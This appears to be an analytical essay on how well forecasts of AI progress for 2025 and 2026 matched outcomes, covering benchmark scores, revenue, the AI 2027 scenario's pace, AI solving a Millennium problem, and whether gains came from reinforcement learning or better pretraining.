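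The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because of luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The starting score of 24% was also measured by OpenAI, while the final score of 40.7% was measured by Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was only 18.7%. Growth from 18.7% to 40.7% adds 1.09 to the log-odds. Someone who started at 24% and predicted 40% expected a gain of only 0.75, but still came close to the final score because the high starting score offset the underestimated growth.

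Epoch AI's analyst was further off, expecting in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and considering even 75% reasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most of the graduate problems would get close to 75%. But those levels were a poor guide to which problems a model could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The analyst also gave too much weight to the jump o3 had made within a month of the benchmark's release.

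### Why respondents overshot on SWE-bench and undershot on Cybench

Respondents expected almost the same amount of progress on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, even though their misses on the two look like opposite errors. The table shows the forecasts in log-odds, starting from o3's score where available.

| Benchmark | Expected gain in log-odds | Actual gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.06 | 0.51 |
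| Cybench | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| OSWorld | 1.53 | 2.10 |

Models made half the expected progress on SWE-bench and almost twice the expected progress on Cybench.

Respondents who predicted high scores on SWE-bench sensibly argued that reasoning models suit programming tasks, that several companies were working hard to raise their scores on it, and that benchmarks often saturate soon after scores start to climb quickly. Epoch AI was puzzled that the outcome was not closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty tasks explained the shortfall, because other analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of the tasks, and in its own tests 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

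OpenAI's auditors later found serious flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, which makes faulty tasks a better explanation than they seemed at the time. If correct solutions failed the tests on all of these tasks, a model could not score much above 84% by solving tasks correctly. It may still score higher if it remembers the original fixes for some of the flawed tasks.

Epoch AI identified two likely mistakes in the few dozen written explanations of Cybench forecasts. Some respondents relied on how hard the tasks sounded instead of extending the existing trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence that a model was good at hacking would bring more scrutiny, but the companies published them.

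The OSWorld result is harder to interpret because respondents forecast a score on one version of the test and the outcome came from another. The test's maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live data from the web.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, though fewer than four in ten did. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the outcome, so most of those who gave one had a realistic sense of their own uncertainty.

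Respondents were less accurate about revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even starting from $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents expected would have produced at most $19.2 billion.

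The benchmark results also did little to settle the disagreement about when AI will outperform people at everything. Respondents who expected this by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, with no statistically significant difference. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still believe they are a poor measure of progress towards replacing human workers.

Predictions that individuals volunteered for 2025 did worse than the survey. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that most of the predictions it collected overestimated progress. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another forecaster expected 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, about twice Gemini 3 Pro's score. Aidan McLaughlin's forecast that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved also did not come true. The collection has a selection effect,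 because people who expect dramatic changes are more likely to make memorable predictions about the coming year. A survey that records everyone's median avoids some of that bias.

### How fast *AI 2027* was running

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which companies fully automate programming and then develop superintelligent AI during 2027. Its numerical predictions cover benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and how much AI speeds up research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared these predictions with what had happened by February 2026. Both helped write the scenario, so they were grading their own work.

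They express the result as a pace:

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{progress along the scenario, in months}}{\text{real time passed, in months}}$$

A pace of 1 means that events are on the scenario's schedule, and a pace of 2 means that they are moving twice as fast. If the world takes 12 months to reach the point that the scenario reaches in six, the pace is 0.5.

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, the events it places in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication, would happen 32 to 51 months after publication. The step from automated programming to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

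The overall figure in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concern computing power. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors instead averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. They considered compute less central because they were more uncertain about how capable a model would be at a given level of compute than about the compute itself.

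SWE-bench Verified was again one of the clearest misses, with the best score rising from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the 85% in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The speed-up that AI gave to research was well behind schedule, mainly because the scenario's authors had lowered their estimate of how large it was in early 2025. A single pace figure doesn't separate that correction to the starting point from slow growth afterwards.

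Grading AI 2027's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon gives two very different results from the same measurements. The time horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph published in April 2025, but that graph contained an error. It had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical result from the underlying model, counting only runs that reached superhuman programming in March 2027, as the scenario does. The lower number is the fairer score for the published forecast, while the higher one is a better test of the model. A newer model from the same team would have produced a result between the two if it had been used in April 2025.

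A note added in July 2026, after more data had come in, raised the overall pace to about 75%. A month later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. But they had also changed the set of predictions, leaving out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, among them the poor one for SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025. So the higher figure alone doesn't show that progress had sped up by that amount.

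The scenario describes what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, and a forecaster's median date can be later. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer, for example, was 2030, while the scenario put it in 2027. A pace below 100% therefore doesn't mean that all the authors expected faster progress than occurred.

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for advanced AI later over the course of 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier, because programming agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected over the previous three to five months. Their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

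By one estimate, AI was speeding up AI progress more in November 2026 than the scenario had predicted. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. Their own August forecasts had given this much acceleration by November a chance of less than 4%, even with the most aggressive assumptions. The estimate is rough and concerns one company, but it suggests that the predictions were too slow, unlike most of the errors they had found in February.

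### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

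The institute took its questions from research papers, prediction websites, AI leaders' public statements and panel members' suggestions. Each question came with background data and rules for deciding the outcome, and accurate forecasters could win prizes. Employees of leading AI companies answered less often than other invited experts, but adjusting for such differences barely changed the results. The panel is much closer to a cross-section of expert opinion than the AI Digest's readers were.

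The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed these and other forecasts in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and usually expected faster progress than most of its members. The table combines his figures with those the Forecasting Research Institute published.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome so far |
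|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3.5 hours (median superforecaster), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

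On FrontierMath, even the panel's forecasts for 2030 were too low. The best score was 19% when the panel answered. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, the median member of the public 50%, and only 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. Models passed 90% more than four years before that date. Scores still rose later than the most optimistic forecasters had hoped. The question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* on the forecasting site Metaculus drew 293 forecasters and resolved as "No" about nine months before a model scored 94%.

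Epoch AI corrected faulty problems in June 2026, so some of the later rise in scores may have come from problems that models could not have answered correctly before. But scores on the original version had already passed Todd's forecast of 32% by the end of 2025, a year before the forecast's target date.

LiveCodeBench Pro consists of problems from programming contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. A reader's comment on the post points out that the hard set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had each solved one of them, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% would have meant about two, so the forecast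 missed by three problems. The benchmark's makers also keep changing the problems, which may be why Todd's figure of 53% is so much higher, but the forecasts were too low on either figure.

The most recent forecasts are of time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that panel members gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert thought models would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The record was 1.5 hours at the time, but before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

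The numbers reveal what trend the panel had in mind. If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months, then in the 8.4 months from the start of the survey to the end of the year it grows from 1.5 hours to

$$1.5 \times 2^{8.4/d} \text{ hours}$$

The median expert's 3.4 hours corresponds to a doubling time of about seven months. Lifland's estimated doubling time of 4.5 months, from the same April, gives 5.5 hours, and Kokotajlo's four months gives 6.4. Todd's forecast of six hours lies between those two. These forecasts looked eight months ahead and differed by almost a factor of two, although the forecasters had looked at the same record and test.

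Some forecasts of practical tasks were more accurate. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who had come third in the AI Digest survey, predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten of these predictions, five that Cotra had given an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. AI was well ahead of schedule in mathematics, a little ahead in video games, and roughly on schedule in making videos and organising events. No AI had planned a wedding for 100 guests, one of the predictions given a 20% chance. Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, but noted that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

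### Research mathematics

Forecasters missed by far the most on unsolved problems in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one by mid-2025.

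The LEAP panel expected an answer sooner but thought one unlikely by 2030. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a median of 20% for 2030. Experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 81% for 2040 and another quarter giving 30% or less. Because the question also counted help to human mathematicians, these forecasts are not directly comparable with the researchers' date of 2054.

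In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem about whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always have smooth solutions. This was about 28 years earlier than forecast. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to expect such progress. In 2025 he predicted that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge within about a year, which Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

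McLaughlin's prediction was also much better than its formal score suggests. It failed because the solution came about nine months after the deadline. The researchers' median was wrong by decades, but nobody could have marked it wrong at the end of 2025. Counting the predictions that have failed by a given date can therefore favour people who expect slow progress.

The panel's question has a similar problem, because the Forecasting Research Institute will count a solution only once the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports it, and Clay's formal validation can take several years. The question could therefore resolve as "No" for the end of 2027 even if a solution had been found by then, and forecasters who gave it a low chance would score well.

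Several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. A year earlier, the best systems had all failed the sixth problem. Cotra had given 80% odds that AI would solve the hardest problem in 2026, but only 20% odds that AI could write from scratch a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By mid-August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that passed formal proof checkers. Cotra still called the prediction about papers ambiguous, because several people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write them.

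Todd traced the 7% forecast to two mistaken beliefs. He had expected FrontierMath to take much longer to saturate, and he had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. Gwern Branwen and others had raised a doubt similar to the second belief, about whether reasoning models would improve much on tasks unlike those in their training. The 2026 results count against a large gap in mathematics, but they don't show how much of the models' skill at finding new ideas carried over from problems with known answers, because developers had also begun to train models on proofs.

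In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that 20 years earlier, even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium problems. He complains that once AI achieves such a thing, people insist that nobody ever doubted it. The dated surveys help check that claim. Less than two years before the event, more than 1,000 researchers put it about three decades away.

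### Why 2025 was easier to predict than 2026

Part of the contrast comes from who made the forecasts. In early 2025, the AI Digest's respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. Several months later, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the LEAP panel expected. The AI Digest had recruited people who expected rapid progress, and they happened to be right. If the institute had also asked its panel about the end of 2025, those forecasts might have been too low as well.

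The choice of trend also mattered. Todd explains that in early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to its earlier rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index also shows the 2024 speedup. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, but progress stayed on the faster one. Todd also gave too little weight to the chance that it would accelerate further. An error in the assumed rate makes a two-year forecast less accurate than a one-year forecast.

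A second mistake was to read percentages on a linear scale. Todd had not fully appreciated that an improvement from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. If the odds keep doubling, someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points will badly underestimate progress.

FrontierMath shows how the two mistakes interact. The three rows of the table start from different scores that a forecaster could reasonably have chosen for the end of 2024. In each row, the projection for 2026 assumes the same gain as in 2025, which ended with a score of 40.7%.

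| Starting score | Projection for the end of 2026, same gain in points | Same gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 79% | 96% |
| 18.7%, o3 as measured by Epoch AI | 63% | 67% |
| 24%, o3 as measured by OpenAI | 57% | 60% |

Only the first row's log-odds projection comes close to the 94% that models had reached by September. Even so, the choice of starting point changes the projection far more than the choice of scale. To get that close, a forecaster had to treat o3's sudden jump as part of the normal trend. Epoch AI's analyst had concluded that giving the jump too much weight was a mistake in 2025, when it made the forecast too high, but the same judgement was roughly right for the following year. The match is less exact than it looks because the later version of FrontierMath includes corrected problems.

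This also limits what the successful forecasts can show about RL. Developers and analysts separately predicted how RL compute would grow and what it would bring, but the benchmark forecasts in this section only project scores over time. Between Epoch AI's measurement of o3 and the end of 2025, the odds of solving a FrontierMath problem roughly tripled. As with Gemini 3 Pro, outsiders don't know how much extra RL compute went into that gain. A forecast of 40% would have been equally accurate if RL compute had grown tenfold or a hundredfold, or if most of the gain had come from better data.

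*AI 2027* included predictions about compute, but its authors could not grade all of them with confidence. In February 2026, their best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though they stressed that companies' secrecy made this extremely uncertain. If the guess was right, capability had risen quickly without much growth in the largest runs. The guess does not show how developers had divided compute between pretraining and RL.

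An older forecast had the opposite combination, with good predictions about compute and bad ones about its effects. Before reasoning models existed, Cotra tried to predict when advanced AI would arrive from the growth of computing power. A retrospective, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computation each dollar would buy. But Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%.

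## Whether progress slowed in 2026

Josh You and Toby Ord both expected gains to weaken once RL compute rivalled pretraining compute. Josh You thought RL compute would then have to grow more slowly, and Ord thought each further increase would cost far more for the same benefit. The main capability scores did not show a slowdown. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best models gained about 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5. It is much less clear whether RL compute had come to rival pretraining compute, because leading developers publish so little about it.

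### What is known about RL compute in 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave one of the few figures on training compute, writing that people tend to overestimate how much Anthropic's models need. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

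In You's central calculation, RL compute would catch up with the compute of the largest training runs at about $3.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Most Claude models of 2026 used less than a third of that amount for all their training, including RL. xAI had probably used about as much, or more, on RL alone for Grok 4 a year earlier. Anthropic therefore seems to have had room to keep raising RL compute, and the slowdown You predicted depends on developers running out of room. However, the Claude figure excludes some models, possibly the largest, and does not separate RL from pretraining.

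Two other developers have reported steady gains from RL. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports an RL recipe that "sustains long, log-linear performance improvement", which would mean about the same gain from each tenfold increase in training. Meta had reported similarly smooth gains for Muse Spark two months earlier. These results cover only two models, neither of which was the strongest of its time.

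METR has seen more evidence than any other outsider. While reviewing Anthropic from August to October 2026, it had access to data on pretraining, RL and the training compute used in each domain, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative.

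### The scores from GPT-5 to the end of 2026

The ECI is well suited to detecting a slowdown because it combines many benchmarks, so it doesn't stop rising when one of them saturates. The table uses the record scores listed by Epoch AI.

| Period | ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 136.6 to 150.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 150.0 to 162.5 | 14.9 |

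If RL compute had been the only source of progress and had caught up with pretraining around the release of Grok 4 in July 2025, You's growth rates imply that progress should then have slowed to about 3 points a year. Claude Fable 5's 90% confidence interval of 159.3 to 165.8 corresponds to 11 to 19 points a year, which is consistent with a mild slowdown but not a fivefold one.

The test is weaker if RL compute caught up later, because Epoch AI's list covers only the few months after You's central date of about April 2026. Between GPT-5.5 Pro in late April and the start of August, the record rose by 0.8 points. That rise is smaller than the uncertainty in a single score, and there had been pauses before, so it doesn't by itself show the predicted slowdown. The record rose by 0.3 points in the two months after GPT-5, then by 4.8 in the next two. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models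 improve*, a LessWrong post from late November, Ivanov reports a newer Epoch AI estimate that puts the trend at 16.6 points a year.

The strongest models of the autumn came out after Epoch AI's list ends, so their progress has to be judged from individual tests. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) gives the starting score on the puzzle test of the same name, and Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's latest one. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reports the first results on its exam. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The latest scores on the exam and the freelance projects come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

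| Test | Early score | Score in between | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (best model, early 2025) | 38.6% with tools (Grok 4, July 2025) | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | – | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, high effort) |

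The rise from 8% to 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam overstates the improvement in the models, because tools such as web search raise scores a great deal. Grok 4's score with tools is a fairer starting point. From that score, the odds of a correct answer rose 4.6-fold in 16 months.

Test setups can matter even more on ARC-AGI-3, the version made of small games. With the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, but Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

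Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was faster in 2025 if we measure it in log-odds. The score rose by 3.0 in the six months to November 2025 and by 3.6 in the following twelve months. But a model that scores 95.8% has almost no room to show further improvement, and other models may have come close to that score earlier in the year.

Results on the Remote Labor Index are the strongest evidence that progress extended beyond mathematics and programming exercises. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21%. Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, so some of its lead may come from more inference compute.

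Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November. It ranked third in Artificial Analysis' combined index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Willison (2026) noted that GPT-6.2 Astra scored a little below Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

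### The speed-up of 2024

The steady pace since 2024 was itself about twice as fast as the pace before. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score had accelerated by 90% in April 2024. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration of 40%, dated to October 2024. A trend with one such break has the form

$$\text{ECI}(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t - t_0)$$

where $b$ is the pace before the break at time $t_0$ and $b + c$ is the pace after it. A 90% acceleration means that $c$ is 0.9 times $b$. The dates are approximate, and April 2024 is five months before o1-preview came out.

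Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible curves on four measures. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the following months, then added another observation and repeated the process. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Curves that kept accelerating also did well on some measures, so the exact shape remains uncertain. But reasoning models showed no clear slowdown up to April 2026, since a straight line predicted their progress well.

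The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML tests how well models write machine learning code with only five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not focused their RL on working under these limits, though it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

The three measures that sped up largely cover mathematics and programming, where RL should help most because a program can check the answers. But RL, inference compute and the use of long chains of thought all increased within a few months of each other, so the timing can't show which one mattered most.

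### A second speed-up at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration to AI assistance. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 speed-up happened at OpenAI, then the leader in the field, and that Anthropic had no such speed-up until late 2025. If each company sped up once, by about twofold, Anthropic's acceleration may just be the effect of large-scale RL arriving there later.

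Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. The table leaves out OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more inference compute.

| Company | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to o1 (December 2024) | 23.2 |
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 11.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 12.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 11.5 |
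| Anthropic | The second Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22.4 |

These figures support nostalgebraist on the timing. OpenAI made a sudden jump with o1 and then kept a steady pace until at least July 2026. Anthropic's pace barely changed when it introduced reasoning models but rose sharply after September 2025. Much of that rise depends on Claude Fable 5. If the last period ends instead with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the pace falls to only 16.4 points a year.

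METR measured the acceleration on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called the AECI, which also covers unreleased models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9-fold estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Such a drop would be expected if the acceleration mostly concerned Anthropic.

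People also disagree about whether Anthropic's pace changed steadily or in one jump. Mowshowitz thinks that a single jump with Claude Mythos could fit the public models alone, but that the internal models rule this out. The LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a 1.63-fold faster pace also fitted well (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026).

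The main evidence for AI assistance comes from how Anthropic's staff work. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer added per day was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implied that coding agents had more than doubled what individual researchers could achieve. Progress need not double as a result, because researchers also need compute for their experiments.

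METR lacked decisive evidence for its estimate of AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR also thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, when nostalgebraist places the break.

The first speed-up shows that progress can accelerate without help from coding agents. Matheus Popst pointed out in a comment on the Alignment Forum that the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before such agents were useful to researchers. Popst thought the acceleration might be temporary, because companies were scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. Dario Amodei made a similar argument in January 2025.

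Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explains that anyone who accepts that progress sped up but doubts that AI contributed much has to conclude that progress itself had become easier, for example through RL.

If Anthropic's progress sped up because it was catching up on RL, its RL compute should have risen sharply in late 2025, OpenAI should show no matching acceleration, and Anthropic's pace should stop rising once it has caught up. If coding agents caused the speedup, other companies that use them should also speed up, and the effect should grow as the agents improve.

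METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. That counts against nostalgebraist's explanation if the same is true of RL compute alone. But Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to RL without making total training compute grow any faster. Monthly data on Anthropic's RL compute would largely settle the question.

### Better pretraining

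On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published evidence for another explanation. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use such measurements to set shared safety limits. If a model gives the correct next token of an unseen text a probability $p_i$ at each of $n$ positions, its loss is

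$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. A lower loss is better. OpenAI's test text was part of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

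In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the old pace, the improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's gains up to late 2025 must therefore have come mostly from later stages of training and from longer thinking. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's own losses and stressed that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. The table gives AECI scores for four OpenAI models, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic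 の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the best base model of the four but scored well below o1. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores were 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning.

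OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, so o3's gain of 6.5 points is one of the better public estimates of the effect of ten times as much RL. A better base model might explain part of the gain, but the losses make that less likely. However, o3 also used more inference compute and may have had better training problems.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. This supports Epoch AI's assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

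In 2026, pretraining probably contributed much more. If better base models drive progress, scores should rise even when RL stays the same, and models should recall more facts. Ivanov separated the effects for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The analysis predicted each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date:

$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{date}$$

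The coefficient $c$, the yearly improvement among models with equally good pretraining, was 6.9 points, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the best open-weight models' progress (52%, range 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov was unsure whether the same split applies to the leading closed models.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's loss fell faster because the company fixed a two-year problem with scaling up pretraining, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with far more compute than before. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up, whereas the improvement should continue or speed up if it came from AI systems doing research.

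Pretraining can also improve without more compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public data and methods from different years. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the start-up Magic reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of the improvement came from efficiency.

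Ord suspected that the sudden change in OpenAI's loss was partly a measurement artefact, according to Mowshowitz. Newer models may train on more code, which would help them predict OpenAI's test text without making them better in general. But Ivanov found that using web text instead of code made little difference for open-weight models. Anthropic's results are also consistent with a real improvement. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than earlier ones and was markedly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2.

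### Longer thinking beyond the training range

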